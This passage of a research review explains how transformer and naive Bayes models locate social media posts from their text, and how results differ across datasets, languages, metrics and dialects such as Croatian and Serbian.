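|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 62.2 km | 21.2 km | 160.7 km |
| 35 k-means regions | 46.7 km | 23.1 km | 177.0 km |
| 75 k-means regions | 41.8 km | 22.2 km | 183.2 km |
| Grid of 9 × 9 cells | 57.3 km | 21.7 km | 182.6 km |
| Grid with cells of fixed size | 46.9 km | 23.0 km | 176.8 km |

Both citations therefore have some support. Regression was best on the two Jodel collections, although the Swiss differences are so small that another training run might reverse them. On the only collection of tweets, every form of classification beat regression, and the best reduced the median error by a third. The mean errors on the tweets were almost equal, at 110.6 km for regression and 107.4 km for classification into 75 regions. Classification seems to have placed more tweets very close to their true locations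 but still made large errors.

Scherrer and Ljubešić suggest that classification did well on the Balkan tweets because they came mostly from a few large cities. A classifier that picks Belgrade or Zagreb is then often almost exactly right, while a regression model that can't distinguish between them predicts somewhere in the countryside. Consistent with this, they found in 2020 that hard posts ended up in a default zone near the average location of the data. They also found that map projections with less distortion gave no better results than raw latitude and longitude, and concluded that their models probably treated the map as a set of separate urban zones.

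Tweets worldwide are also concentrated in cities, and the places that a post could fit may be on different continents. The Balkan result is therefore probably the better guide for a worldwide model. It favours a classifier over the approach Lutsai and Lampert chose, though they did not test one on their own data.

Classification has a built-in error, because every post in a region gets the same coordinates. With 75 k-means regions, the typical distance from a post to the centre of its region was 3 km in the Balkan data but 18 km in the German and Austrian data. On a grid of one-degree cells, it was around 35 km in both. This error matters little when the model is usually off by 170 km, but coarse cells would be too imprecise for finding a neighbourhood. Classifiers do train faster than regression models. On the Balkan tweets, they reached their best results after two to five passes through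 the data, while regression needed 28.

### Predicting the venue

Classification can also work at very small scales if the map covers only one city. Li, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *A Transformer-based Framework for POI-level Social Post Geolocation*, trained a system called transTagger to name the venue a tweet came from. They took 242 venues in central Melbourne and 9,666 in Singapore from Google, then labelled each geotagged tweet with a venue less than 100 metres away, discarding tweets with no venue that close.

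BERT produces a summary vector for each piece of text, including the tweet, the profile's location and description, and the name of the app that sent the tweet. Three more transformer layers combine these vectors with one for the posting time, and a softmax layer assigns each venue a probability. The most probable venue was correct for 72.0% of the Melbourne tweets and 61.9% of the Singapore tweets. A model trained on both cities was correct 64.9% of the time, with a mean error of 3.7 km, so it can hardly ever have confused the two.

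Li and colleagues also tried two versions that used broader categories, such as "park", alongside the individual venue. Neither was better at getting the top answer right.

transTagger used profiles, the sending app and the posting time as well as text, so none of these results shows what text alone can do. Posting time may help a lot with venues, because few people tweet from an office block at midnight. In Melbourne, an older kind of neural network that used text and time correctly located 67.9% of tweets, compared with 60.5% for a similar network designed for text. The test was also easier than real use, because every tweet came from near a listed venue, and many tweets may have named the venue, as automatic check-in messages do.

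Developers have nevertheless used transTagger. *A Social Data-Driven System for Identifying Estate-related Events and Topics* (2025) describes software that finds posts about problems in housing estates and uses transTagger to estimate the locations of posts without a geotag.

### Choosing and fine-tuning the pretrained model

A builder also has to choose which pretrained model to start from. In 2020 Scherrer and Ljubešić compared several options, using regression each time. On the Balkan tweets, an older method based on short character sequences had a median error of 82.2 km. A BERT pretrained only on the competition's own posts had an error of 48.1 km, multilingual BERT 44.9 km, and a model for Croatian, Slovenian and English 42.7 km. The order was the same in the other two collections. Most of the improvement on the Balkan tweets came from switching to a transformer, and pretraining on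 huge corpora reduced the error by only a few more kilometres. Scherrer and Ljubešić think this is because those corpora contain mostly standard language, with few dialect features.

A more suitable model can still make a large difference. The following year, Scherrer and Ljubešić switched to BERTić, a new model pretrained on Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian. The median error on that year's development data fell from 40.1 km to 30.1 km. On the final test it was only 15.5 km, but the test tweets were probably easier by chance. They all dated from after March 2020, and Scherrer and Ljubešić suggest that pandemic restrictions on movement had made people easier to locate.

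Scherrer and Ljubešić had no ready-made model for Swiss German, so they continued pretraining a standard German one on Swiss German text from the web. This gave a median error of 18.3 km on the development data, while pretraining on the Swiss text alone gave 22.1 km. The Swiss corpus had only about 9 million words, compared with more than 2 billion for the German model. In the same competition, Găman, Cojocariu and Ionescu (2021), in *UnibucKernel*, combined a fine-tuned German BERT with two other kinds of model and came third. Their median error was 23.6 km, about 6 km more than that of Scherrer and Ljubešić's single model. Always guessing the average location gave 53.1 km. The two teams' systems differed in several ways, but the extra pretraining on Swiss German is a likely reason for the gap.

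Using a vocabulary of 3,000 word pieces instead of the usual 30,000 increased the median error on the Balkan tweets from 59.9 km to 92.7 km. Scherrer and Ljubešić had expected the smaller vocabulary to work better because the model would split unfamiliar dialect spellings into smaller, more reusable parts.

The number of passes a model needs through the training data depends on how much data there is. In one 2020 study, the best models needed about four passes for 337,000 German and Austrian conversations and about 50 for 22,600 Swiss ones. With more passes, the models began to memorise the training posts. To avoid this, researchers usually save the model at regular intervals and keep the version with the lowest error on the development data. Lutsai and Lampert stopped after three passes through their 2.7 million tweets because the error had stopped falling. Long inputs are rarely necessary.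 BERT accepts up to 512 tokens, but a limit of 128 worked equally well for the Balkan and Swiss posts and used less memory.

### Combining regression with a gazetteer

Projects still locate posts by extracting place names, which Li describes as a common approach. Edwards and colleagues combined this method with regression to locate British wildlife tweets, which seldom contained a detectable place name.

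Their best regression model was the RoBERTa with extra pretraining on wildlife tweets. Adding 14,658 geotagged posts from the photo-sharing site Flickr to its labelled training data reduced the median error from 39.8 km to 38.0 km.

For the gazetteer step, two programs looked for place names, and a name counted only if both found it. If a tweet contained several, the software used the most specific one, so "Cold Ashby, Northamptonshire" took priority over "Northamptonshire". It then looked up the name in OpenStreetMap data and used the regression model's guess to settle any ambiguity.

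Combining the regression model with the gazetteer reduced the overall median error only from 38.0 km to 36.5 km, because so few tweets contained a detectable place name. For the 872 that did, the median error was 15.0 km with regression alone and 1.3 km with the combination. Taking the gazetteer's top result without using the regression model gave a similar median of 1.9 km, but raised the mean from 39 km to 50 km, which suggests that this method more often chose a distant place with the same name. Restricting the gazetteer to the United Kingdom worked about as well as using the regression model to choose among its results, with a median of 0.9 km and a mean of 39 km. A builder who already knows the country may therefore not need a transformer to choose between places with the same name.

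Edwards and colleagues also tested two general-purpose language models from 2024, using written instructions and no fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a median error of 62.9 km, which fell to 51.0 km when the prompt included five example tweets with their coordinates. The small, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 3 had a median error of 81.9 km with examples, and gave no usable coordinates for 21% of the tweets. The fine-tuned RoBERTa was more accurate than either, with a median error of 38.0 km. The difference in mean error was larger, with RoBERTa at 100 km, GPT-4o at 165 km and LLaMA 3 at 301 km. This may be partly because RoBERTa was fine-tuned only on British locations, so it was unlikely to predict a place overseas.

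RoBERTa may also have had a less legitimate advantage, because tweets by the same author may have been in both the training and test sets. Edwards and colleagues describe dividing the tweets into these sets but do not mention keeping each author's tweets together. Two of the tweets they list as successes are bird counts from Uttoxeter Quarry, both addressed to the same Staffordshire birdwatching account. If similar reports were in the training data, the model could have located these by matching them to others from the same person, which GPT-4o could not do from five random examples. Both prompted models date from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of how current ones would do.

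## Measuring accuracy and comparing languages

The fine-tuned RoBERTa located British wildlife tweets with a median error of 38 km, while Lutsai and Lampert's text-only model had a median error of 176.5 km on tweets from around the world. The lower error does not make RoBERTa the better model, because it only had to choose between places in Britain. Comparisons between languages have a similar problem. A model may score higher in Turkish than in English because Turkish tweets contain better clues, or just because so many people who tweet in Turkish live in Istanbul.

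### What each measure shows

| Measure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct predictions divided by all predictions | How often does the model name the right region? |
| Accuracy within 161 km | Share of predictions within 100 miles of the true point | How often is the model at least in the right area? |
| Median error | Distance that half of the predictions stay within | How far off is a typical prediction? |
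| Mean error | Average distance over all predictions | How large are the errors when the worst ones count too? |
| Macro average | A score for each region, then the plain average of those scores | How well does the model do in an average region, however few people live there? |
| Majority-class baseline | Score for always guessing the most common region | How well could a program do without reading the posts? |
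| Calibration | Stated probabilities compared with how often the predictions are right | Can users trust the model's confidence? |

The 161 km threshold is arbitrary. According to Mourad and colleagues' 2019 guide, Cheng and colleagues tried distances from 0 to 4,000 miles on American users, and later researchers settled on 100 miles (161 km) and applied it worldwide. In a worldwide list of cities that many of them used, neighbouring cities are on average about 50 to 75 km apart, so a prediction can be two cities off and still count as correct. The threshold is an especially weak test in small countries. In Han and colleagues' data, always guessing Amsterdam was accurate to within 161 km for 79% of Dutch-language users, but gave the right city for only 17.5%.

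The median error doesn't reflect how large the errors are in the worst half of predictions. In a 2016 competition to find users' home locations, the leading systems from two teams, CSIRO and Fuji Xerox, both used profile metadata as well as tweets. Their median errors were 21 km and 16 km, but their mean errors were much further apart, at 1,928 km and 1,122 km, because CSIRO's system put 20% of users in the wrong country and Fuji Xerox's put only 13% there. Yet CSIRO's system identified the right city for 53% of users, compared with 48% for Fuji Xerox's. A journalist looking for witnesses in one city might prefer CSIRO's system, while a health agency counting cases by country would prefer Fuji Xerox's. Mourad and colleagues compared all eleven systems from the competition in pairs. For as many as 6 of the 55 pairs, two measures showed statistically significant differences in favor of opposite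 systems.

Macro averages show whether a high score comes from a few big cities. Suppose 54 of 100 test users live in Istanbul and the other 46 each live in a different town. A program that always answers "Istanbul" has an accuracy of 54%. Its recall, the share of a place's users that it finds, is 100% for Istanbul and zero for every other town, so its macro recall is about 2%. Its precision, the share of users assigned to a place who really live there, is 54% for Istanbul and, by convention, zero for towns it never names, so its macro precision is about 1%. Macro averages over thousands of small places are noisy, because a town with one test user counts as much as Istanbul, and that one user can move the town's recall from 0 to 100%.

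In *Inferring the Origin Locations of Tweets with Quantitative Confidence*, Priedhorsky, Culotta and Del Valle (2013) describe a way to test calibration for models that spread probability over a map. For each tweet, they find the smallest area that should contain the true location with a given probability, such as 50%, and then count how often it does. If only 30% of the tweets fall inside their 50% areas, the model is overconfident. A calibrated model may still be imprecise. They found that their own model's stated probabilities were reliable, but its mean error was roughly 1,800 km and its areas averaged up to 900,000 square kilometres, about the size of Nigeria. That model used profile locations and time zones as well as the tweets' text.

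For a classifier, the equivalent check is to take all the posts for which the model gave its top region a probability of about 0.8 and see whether it was right for about 80% of them. Developers should repeat the check for each language, because overconfidence in Thai and underconfidence in English can cancel out when results are pooled across languages.

### Thirteen languages and one method

Mourad, Scholer and Sanderson compared thirteen languages in detail in *Language Influences on Tweeter Geolocation* (2017). They rebuilt Han and colleagues' text-only method and trained a separate classifier for each language to choose among 3,709 cities. They used naive Bayes classifiers, which score each city by multiplying its share of the training users by the probability of each of the user's words in that city, as if the words were independent.

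The tweets came from two collections. One covered five months in late 2011 and early 2012, and had lost more than a quarter of its users by the time the researchers downloaded it again. The other covered nine months of 2014. The researchers defined a user's home as the city where they had posted most of their geotagged tweets, and every test user had at least ten such tweets. The results therefore apply to home locations, and the classifiers had more text than a single post provides.

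| Language | Classifier, 2011–12 | Always guessing the largest city, 2011–12 | Classifier's macro precision, 2011–12 | Classifier, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11% | 2% | 4.7% | 7% |
| French | 13% | 10% | 3.3% | 12% |
| Italian | 15% | 9% | 1.8% | 12% |
| Dutch | 25% | 16% | 7.7% | 23% |
| Spanish | 29% | 12% | 2.7% | 20% |
| Portuguese | 31% | 23% | 3.6% | 35% |
| Russian | 33% | 34% | 0.6% | 9% |
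| Indonesian | 40% | 27% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Malay | 41% | 25% | 8.6% | 37% |
| Thai | 43% | 32% | 26.7% | 28% |
| Korean | 45% | 45% | 4.6% | 25% |
| Arabic | 49% | 39% | 5.9% | 26% |
| Turkish | 54% | 54% | 2.7% | 37% |

The Turkish classifier was five times as accurate as the English one, but this doesn't show that Turkish posts are easier to locate, because always answering "Istanbul" would have been just as accurate. For Russian, always answering "Moscow" would have beaten the classifier by a percentage point, and the classifier's average precision across cities was only 0.6%.

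Subtracting the baseline from accuracy changes the order of the languages. Spanish gained the most, at 17 percentage points, followed by Malay at 16. English gained 9 points, less than Arabic, but that gain was about five times its tiny baseline, the largest multiple of any language. French had about the same accuracy as English but gained only 3 points. English also had higher macro precision than Turkish. Thai had by far the highest macro precision, perhaps partly because its users lived in far fewer cities than those of any other language.

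If some languages contained better clues than others, the languages should rank in a similar order in both collections. Mourad and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.46, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Russian fell from 33% to 9%, while French and Dutch hardly changed. They concluded that something other than language was behind the differences. That is reasonable, but a moderate correlation between two collections with different users and dates could also occur if language had some effect.

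### Why the spread of users matters

Han and colleagues had suggested that accuracy depends on how a language's users are distributed, and measured this with entropy:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the share of the language's users who live in city c. Entropy is zero if they all live in one city, and rises as they spread more evenly over more cities. In Han and colleagues' data, entropy was 6.28 for English, 2.89 for Turkish and 2.70 for Thai.

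Entropy across cities does not measure how widely a language is spoken. Most German speakers live in a small part of Europe, but German had an entropy of 6.21, almost as high as English, because its speakers are spread over many medium-sized cities. Arabic is an official language in more than twenty countries but had an entropy of only 3.28, because the Arabic-language users in the collection were concentrated in a few cities.

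Mourad and colleagues tested several features of each language's data to see which went with accuracy. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a negative one means that accuracy fell as the feature rose:

| Feature | Correlation with city accuracy, 2011–12 | Correlation with city accuracy, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of users across cities | −0.87 | −0.69 |
| Number of cities | −0.76 | −0.40 |
| Number of users | −0.57 | −0.39 |
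| Number of tweets | −0.51 | −0.38 |
| Location-indicative words, relative to the number of tweets | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Entropy was the best predictor in both collections. The number of countries could not have explained much, because every language had users in dozens of them, even Thai. (Some of these were probably travellers, and others may be mistakes by the software that identified the languages.)

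Many tweets contain nothing that points to a city, so the classifier guesses the city with the most training users. That guess is right a third of the time if a third of a language's users live there, but it is nearly always wrong if the users are spread over hundreds of cities. When users are that spread out, the classifier also has fewer examples from which to learn each city's words.

Some of the correlation is built into the measure, since low entropy usually means that one city is very large, and the baseline's score is that city's share. Macro precision, which gives that city no extra weight, correlated less strongly with entropy, at −0.49 in the first collection (not statistically significant) and −0.63 in the second (significant). So concentration may help a little even when all cities count equally. With only thirteen languages, these estimates are rough. The finding also applies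 mainly to accuracy, because the number of users and the number of test cities predicted the median error about as well as entropy did.

### How far this holds for transformers

Training can push a transformer to fall back on big cities for the same reason. If most Turkish training tweets come from Istanbul, the model lowers its average loss by giving Istanbul a high probability when a post has no clues. But a transformer may also find more clues, and it would then rely on this fallback less. There is little evidence on this, because few text-only results for transformers are broken down by language. Lutsai and Lampert's worldwide test covered 63 languages, but their paper reports errors only for all languages combined.

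They also trained a model on 3 million tweets from Britain, France and Canada, and reported its errors on another 300,000 by country. This model used profile text as well as tweets:

| | Britain | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tweets | 1,772,344 | 366,882 | 860,834 |
| Test tweets in English | 93% | 15% | 92% |
| Test tweets in French | 1% | 71% | 3% |
| Median error | 3.3 km | 5.9 km | 3.9 km |
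| Mean error | 31 km | 66 km | 107 km |
| Within 161 km | 97% | 92% | 95% |

Lutsai and Lampert attribute the larger errors in France to its having about a fifth as many training tweets as Britain, and the large mean error in Canada to the size of the country. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm them. France also differs from Britain in language and is more than twice as large. Canada had a lower median error than France but a higher mean, probably because placing a Toronto tweet in Vancouver produces an error of more than 3,000 km.

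The test data included 2,737 French-language tweets from Canada, but Lutsai and Lampert do not report errors for these tweets separately from errors for English-language Canadian tweets. Doing so would have allowed a comparison of the two languages within one country. The very low medians also provide little evidence about the effect of language, since many profiles name a city.

Scherrer and Ljubešić's results from the Jodel app come closer to a text-only comparison. Their transformer had a median error of about 21 km in German-speaking Switzerland and 161 km in Germany and Austria. People in both areas write forms of German, so a difference between languages cannot explain the gap. Germany and Austria together are more than ten times as large as German-speaking Switzerland, which must account for much of it, although Swiss users also tend to write in dialect. Ranking languages by error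 in kilometres therefore requires a baseline for each area.

### Separating the possible causes

The number of countries that share a language matters more for predicting countries than for predicting cities. Han and colleagues tested what happens if a program identifies a user's language and always answers with the most common city for that language. The table compares the country of that city with the predictions of classifiers trained on one language each:

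| Language | Right country, always guessing one city | Right country, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | 98% | 97% |
| Portuguese | 95% | 96% |
| English | 66% | 75% |
| Arabic | 46% | 75% |
| Spanish | 32% | 80% |

The Portuguese classifier scored higher, but the Spanish one learned far more from its users' words. Knowing that a user wrote in Portuguese was almost enough to place them in Brazil, whereas Spanish-language users were spread over many countries and their words helped to identify which one they were in.

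The amount of training data seems to matter less than expected, at least for older methods. Mourad and colleagues trained classifiers for six languages on 10% to 100% of the available users. More data raised accuracy only slightly, though it improved the median error more. Between the two collections, the number of Turkish-language users rose from 24,000 to 211,000, but accuracy fell from 54% to 37%, perhaps because Twitter had spread beyond Istanbul. Priedhorsky and colleagues found that about 30,000 tweets were enough for good estimates, though their model could also use profiles.

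The density of the training data may matter more than the total amount. *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models* (2025) tested a fine-tuned language model on written descriptions of places, which are much more explicit than social media posts. The model did worse in Australia than in New Zealand, and the paper suggests that a fixed number of training records covers fewer place names per square kilometre in a larger country. The method also worked in Spanish, placing 76% of descriptions from Mexico within 10 km of the correct location.

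The way a model splits text into tokens can put some languages at a disadvantage before training begins. Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues searched the vocabularies of language models for the English names of 4,916 cities with more than 100,000 people (*Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models*, 2025). BERT's vocabulary includes London and Paris but not Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, so BERT has to recognise that name from several fragments. Multilingual BERT's vocabulary has more city names from outside the English-speaking world and fewer from North America and Oceania.

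It is unclear how much this affects location prediction. A model can learn to recognise a name from its fragments, but in Scherrer and Ljubešić's tests on Balkan tweets, a vocabulary of very short pieces increased the median error by more than half. Text preparation may also have hurt the Korean classifier in Mourad and colleagues' thirteen-language study. They discarded every token shorter than three characters, and the names of Seoul and Busan are normally two characters long in Korean. If the software counted them as two characters, it deleted some of the best evidence of location whenever either name was a separate token. That could help explain why the Korean classifier did no better than its baseline, but nobody has tested this.

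A model may also have seen less about some places in pretraining. Decoupes and colleagues asked language models which country a given city is in, and found weaker knowledge of several African, Eastern European and Middle Eastern regions. The ten models they tested are now old, with the newest from 2024. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) tested models on factual questions about five countries. The models did better when the language matched the country, such as Japanese for Japan, though English was generally the strongest language. Neither study tested whether a model can tell where an author is, but a post that names a town will be less useful to a model that does not associate the town with its country.

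Fine-tuning may close some of these gaps. *ATD-Trans* (2026) tested models on Japanese travel writing and its English translation. Llama found place names well in the English text but poorly in the Japanese. A fine-tuned multilingual model, mLUKE, did about equally well in both, with an F1 of around 0.85. Weak knowledge of a region may matter less for some tasks. Decoupes and colleagues cite earlier tests in which models sorted English tweets about disasters by topic. The models did better on earthquakes in Ecuador and Mexico than on most hurricanes in the United States.

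About 85% of the place references in the Ecuador tweets named only the country, compared with about 15% in the tweets about American hurricanes. Tweets that name only a country don't contain enough information for even a model with perfect geographical knowledge to find a town or street.

Whether to train one model for all languages or one for each is a choice that developers can control. Han and colleagues compared the two options using naive Bayes:

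| Language | Test users | One model for all languages | One model per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5,916 | 13.4% | 16.9% |
| Spanish | 945 | 26.7% | 36.2% |
| Portuguese | 673 | 23.2% | 40.0% |
| Indonesian | 398 | 32.4% | 44.0% |
| Dutch | 342 | 17.3% | 29.8% |
| Japanese | 298 | 33.6% | 46.3% |
| Russian | 217 | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Turkish | 186 | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| Arabic | 164 | 35.4% | 45.7% |
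| Thai | 154 | 27.9% | 32.5% |

City accuracy was higher in eight of the ten languages when each language had its own model. The exceptions were Russian and Turkish, where one city dominated and there was little to gain. A naive Bayes model that mixes languages has to use the same starting probabilities for everyone, which may explain part of the difference.

This result does not necessarily apply to transformers, which can recognise the language from the context. In Scherrer and Ljubešić's tests on the Balkan tweets, a model for Croatian, Slovenian and English barely beat multilingual BERT, while switching to BERTić improved results much more. The choice of pretraining text may therefore matter more than the number of languages in it.

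A fair test would keep everything except the language the same. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026) does this by translating geography questions from English into 16 other languages and having two proficient speakers check each translation. Translating posts would not work for locating their authors, because it removes the original slang and spelling. The nearest equivalent is to compare people who live in the same city but write in different languages, such as French and English speakers in Montreal, using equal numbers of training posts and equally long test posts. If accuracy still differed, location and the amount of data could not explain the difference.

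### Rural users and small towns

Accuracy can differ as much within a language as between languages. In a study of American counties cited in Mourad and colleagues' 2019 guide, Johnson and others (2017) found that existing methods were significantly less accurate for rural users than for urban ones. They trained on samples with different mixes of users to separate two possible causes, the shortage of rural users in the data and the design of the algorithms. The shortage is well documented, and the guide also cites evidence that geotagged posts on Twitter, Flickr and Foursquare come disproportionately from cities.

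Results from the 2016 competition suggest that text-only methods have particular trouble with small places. IBM's entry, the only one known to have used just tweet text, named the right city for 22.5% of users, but its macro F1, which counts every city equally, was only 0.05. CSIRO's best system, which also used profiles, had a much smaller gap, with an accuracy of 52.9% and a macro F1 of 0.45. A likely reason is that a profile can name a small town that hardly appears in the training data, whereas a text model has to learn the town's vocabulary from examples. This evidence comes from only one text-only system, which predates transformers. A transformer may have learned about some small towns during pretraining, but that needs testing.

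Metadata does not remove the differences between languages and countries. Zhang, DeLucia and Dredze (2022), in *Changes in Tweet Geolocation over Time*, tested Carmen 2.0, a tool that ignores the words of a tweet. It looks up geotags and the location field of the author's profile in a list of places. The test used 15.3 million geotagged tweets from 2013 to 2021:

| | English | Other languages | United States | Other countries |
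|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets for which Carmen gave a location | 49.6% | 41.8% | 50.6% | 42.7% |
| Right state or province | 94.4% | 66.8% | 99.9% | 60.8% |
| Right city | 47.7% | 20.3% | 53.8% | 18.9% |
| Within 10 miles | 81% | 84% | 79% | 84% |

The last three rows cover only tweets for which Carmen gave a location. In every group, it named the right country for more than 99% of these tweets. This is unsurprising because it could read the same place labels that supplied the correct answers.

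In the last two rows, Carmen named the right city much less often for tweets in other languages, but placed slightly more of them within 10 miles. Zhang and colleagues compared city names as strings of text, so a correct answer with a different spelling, such as "Wien" instead of "Vienna", may have counted as wrong. The scoring therefore probably explains part of the apparent gap between languages. Studies that compare city names across languages should compare coordinates as well.

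The original Carmen's list of places had 7,041 entries, which its developers had built mostly from English-language American tweets. Carmen 2.0's list has 73,921 entries, with names in many languages. The longer list raised the share of non-English tweets that Carmen could locate from 32% to 42%, while the share for English rose by less than two percentage points.

Carmen 2.0 still leaves out cities with fewer than 15,000 people. Zhang and colleagues excluded them partly for speed and partly for privacy, since people are harder to identify within a larger population. A village can therefore be missing from a map of the results by design, which matters to anyone using the map to plan disaster relief. The share of test tweets Carmen could locate also fell from 80–90% for 2013 and 2014 to less than 20% for those after 2018, as Twitter's location metadata became scarcer.

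### The minimum to report for each language

Mourad and colleagues recommend reporting macro averages alongside accuracy or distance errors, and adding a majority-class baseline for large regions such as countries. Comparisons between languages need this baseline for cities too. A report should also give the number of test posts and authors, what input the model received, and how many regions it could predict. If the model gives probabilities, readers also need a calibration figure, such as how often the true location falls within its 50% and 90% areas.

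The table applies this to the English and Turkish classifiers that Han and colleagues trained separately. Both used only the text of users' geotagged tweets and chose from 3,709 cities.

| Figure | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Test users | 5,916 | 186 |
| City accuracy | 16.9% | 52.2% |
| City baseline | 1.9% | 53.8% |
| Country accuracy | 74.6% | 93.0% |
| Country baseline | 65.5% | 93.0% |
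| Median error | 632 km | 0 km |
| Mean error | Not reported | Not reported |
| Macro F1 across cities | Not reported | Not reported |
| Calibration | Not reported | Not reported |

With only 186 test users, the Turkish accuracy has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the small gap between the classifier and the baseline could be due to chance. Always answering "Istanbul" also gives a median error of 0 km, so the classifier's median error is not evidence that it locates users well.

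## Telling regions apart within one language

The language of a post in Thai is usually enough to identify the country, but a post in Arabic could come from many countries. To narrow these down, a model has to rely on regional differences within the language, and many posts contain none.

Separate languages usually differ even in their most common words. A Dane writes *jeg* for "I" and *ikke* for "not", while a Swede writes *jag* and *inte*, so almost any sentence is enough to tell them apart. Croats and Serbs share most of their everyday vocabulary, so a short post from Zagreb can look exactly like one from Belgrade. Hofmann and colleagues tested GlotLID, an off-the-shelf language-recognition program, on tweets from both regions. It was right for 93% of the tweets from Denmark, Norway and Sweden, but for only 32% of those from Bosnia, Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia. Random guessing among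 those four would have been right 25% of the time.

GlotLID labelled more than 80% of the Balkan tweets as Croatian, partly because of the alphabet. Its developers had trained it mostly on formal texts, where Serbian often appears in Cyrillic, but many Serbs use Latin letters on social media. Transformers that Hofmann and colleagues fine-tuned on tweets did better, at 73% for the Balkan countries and 98% for the Scandinavian ones. On news articles in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, a fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 0.997. Articles are longer than tweets and usually follow a national standard, which probably explains most of the difference.

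### Spelling, vocabulary and grammar

In the Balkans, someone tweeting about a nice evening would write "nice" as *lijepo* in Zagreb and *lepo* in Belgrade. Both come from the same Old Slavic word, whose vowel became *ije* or *je* in the west of the area and mostly *e* in the east. People spell the word as they say it, so the tweet shows part of the author's accent. English spelling doesn't show most accents. For example, an American and a New Zealander pronounce "pen" differently but write it the same way.

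Vocabulary is a second clue. "Family" is usually *obitelj* in Croatian and *porodica* in Serbian. Grammar can differ too. "I'll gather" is typically *ja ću okupiti* in Croatian and *ja ću da okupim* in Serbian.

Neither *lijepo* nor *porodica* identifies the country on its own, because both are also common in Bosnia and Montenegro. A tweet with both words probably comes from one of those two countries, because *lijepo* makes most of Serbia unlikely and *porodica* makes Croatia unlikely. A method that counts words can combine this evidence, and a transformer can also learn from how ordinary words fit together grammatically.

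None of this helps locate a tweet that says only *dobro jutro* ("good morning"), which is the same in all four countries, or an author who has moved from Belgrade to Zagreb and still writes *lepo*.

Arabic dialects have no standard spelling (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026, *NADI 2026*). Writers can therefore spell words more as they pronounce them, but two people from the same town may spell the same word differently. A model has to learn, often from few examples, that these spellings represent the same word.

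### Training on words and coordinates together

Hofmann and colleagues developed geoadaptation, a way to teach a model such differences before fine-tuning. As in ordinary pretraining, the model predicts words that have been hidden in a post. It must also predict the post's longitude and latitude from the vector of each hidden word. For example, if the hidden word is *lijepo* in a tweet from Split, on the Croatian coast, the model must use the same vector to predict both the word and the city's coordinates. After many such tweets, words and spellings from the same area tend to have similar vectors.

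The two errors come in different units, so simply adding them could let one swamp the other. The better version of the method learns how to weight them:

L = ½(e^(−a) · L_word + a) + ½(e^(−b) · L_place + b)

L_word is the loss for the hidden words, and L_place is the average error in longitude and latitude. The model learns a and b during training. Raising a gives word prediction less weight, but the separate "+ a" term increases the total loss, which keeps that weight from falling to zero. For a fixed L_word, the total loss is lowest when a is the logarithm of L_word, which makes the weighted word loss exactly 1. The same holds for b and L_place, so the two weighted losses end up about equal. In the Balkan model, a was 1.12 and b was −1.22, which gave the coordinate loss about ten times the weight of the word loss.

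Hofmann and colleagues used equal numbers of posts from each country in this stage: 20,000 for each Balkan country, 100,000 for each Scandinavian one, and 5,000 each for Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They then fine-tuned the models to choose among 75 regions, an approach that suits some collections better than predicting coordinates. For comparison, they trained other models on the same extra posts with word prediction only. The table gives the results on the test data:

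| | Balkan tweets | Scandinavian tweets | German-language Jodel posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error, extra training on words only | 16.7 km | 101.2 km | 196.2 km |
| Median error, best geoadapted model | 12.1 km | 97.1 km | 193.2 km |
| Right country, best geoadapted model | 73% | 98% | 86% |
| Right country, random guessing | 25% | 33% | 33% |

Geoadaptation reduced the Balkan error by more than a quarter, but the other two errors by only 3 or 4 km. Better tuning is unlikely to explain the gains, because Hofmann and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the comparison models and reused it for the geoadapted ones.

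### Dialect or crowding?

The Balkan countries were the hardest to tell apart, although the distances make Balkan dialects look the most distinctive and German ones the least. The country test sets had equal numbers of posts per country, so a large country gave no advantage. Choosing among four countries is harder than choosing among three, but that explains only part of the gap between 73% and 98% accuracy. Distance errors can be large even when the country is easy to identify, as with Swedish tweets, because Sweden is about 1,500 km long.

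Location error depends heavily on where people live. The median error for the Balkan tweets is small because they are concentrated in a few large cities. Hofmann and colleagues report that most of the German-language posts come from rural areas. They also merged the Swiss posts with those from Germany and Austria, which had been much harder to locate in earlier work.

The choice of test tweets also had a large effect. The geoadapted Balkan model had a median error of 23.9 km on the development data and 12.1 km on the test data. The dialects were the same, so something else roughly halved the error, perhaps the pandemic restrictions that Scherrer and Ljubešić suggested as a factor for the same test set. Most of the difference between 12, 97 and 193 km therefore probably reflects the size of the areas and the clustering of users. Measuring how much dialect contributes would require at least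 the error from always guessing the best single point in each area, which Hofmann and colleagues do not report.

Two of their other experiments come closer to isolating dialect. In one, they added "This is" and a blank to the end of each Balkan tweet and had the model fill the blank with one of 14 city names. They used 100 tweets per city, so Belgrade counted no more than Bor, a small Serbian mining town. Geoadaptation had trained the model on coordinates, but not on naming the city a tweet came from. It was right 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the model trained on words only and 7% for random guessing. Correcting for the model's general bias toward some city names raised the best result to 39%.

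The model trained only on words nearly always answered Belgrade, Sarajevo or Zagreb. When the geoadapted models were wrong, they more often chose somewhere close by, such as Dubrovnik for tweets from Split. One version even assigned many Dubrovnik tweets to Bar, further down the coast in Montenegro. A model that relied on dialect would make mistakes like these, but local news and place names could produce the same pattern, and Hofmann and colleagues do not mention removing them.

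The other experiment tested the dialect features themselves. Hofmann and colleagues hid a word whose regional forms differ in sound, such as *lijepo* or *lepo*, and had the model choose between the two forms from the rest of the tweet. The best geoadapted model chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained on words only. For pairs of different words, such as *porodica* and *obitelj*, the figures were 91% and 87%. Both models had learned which forms go together, and geoadaptation improved accuracy more for sounds than for vocabulary.

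### The Arabic competitions

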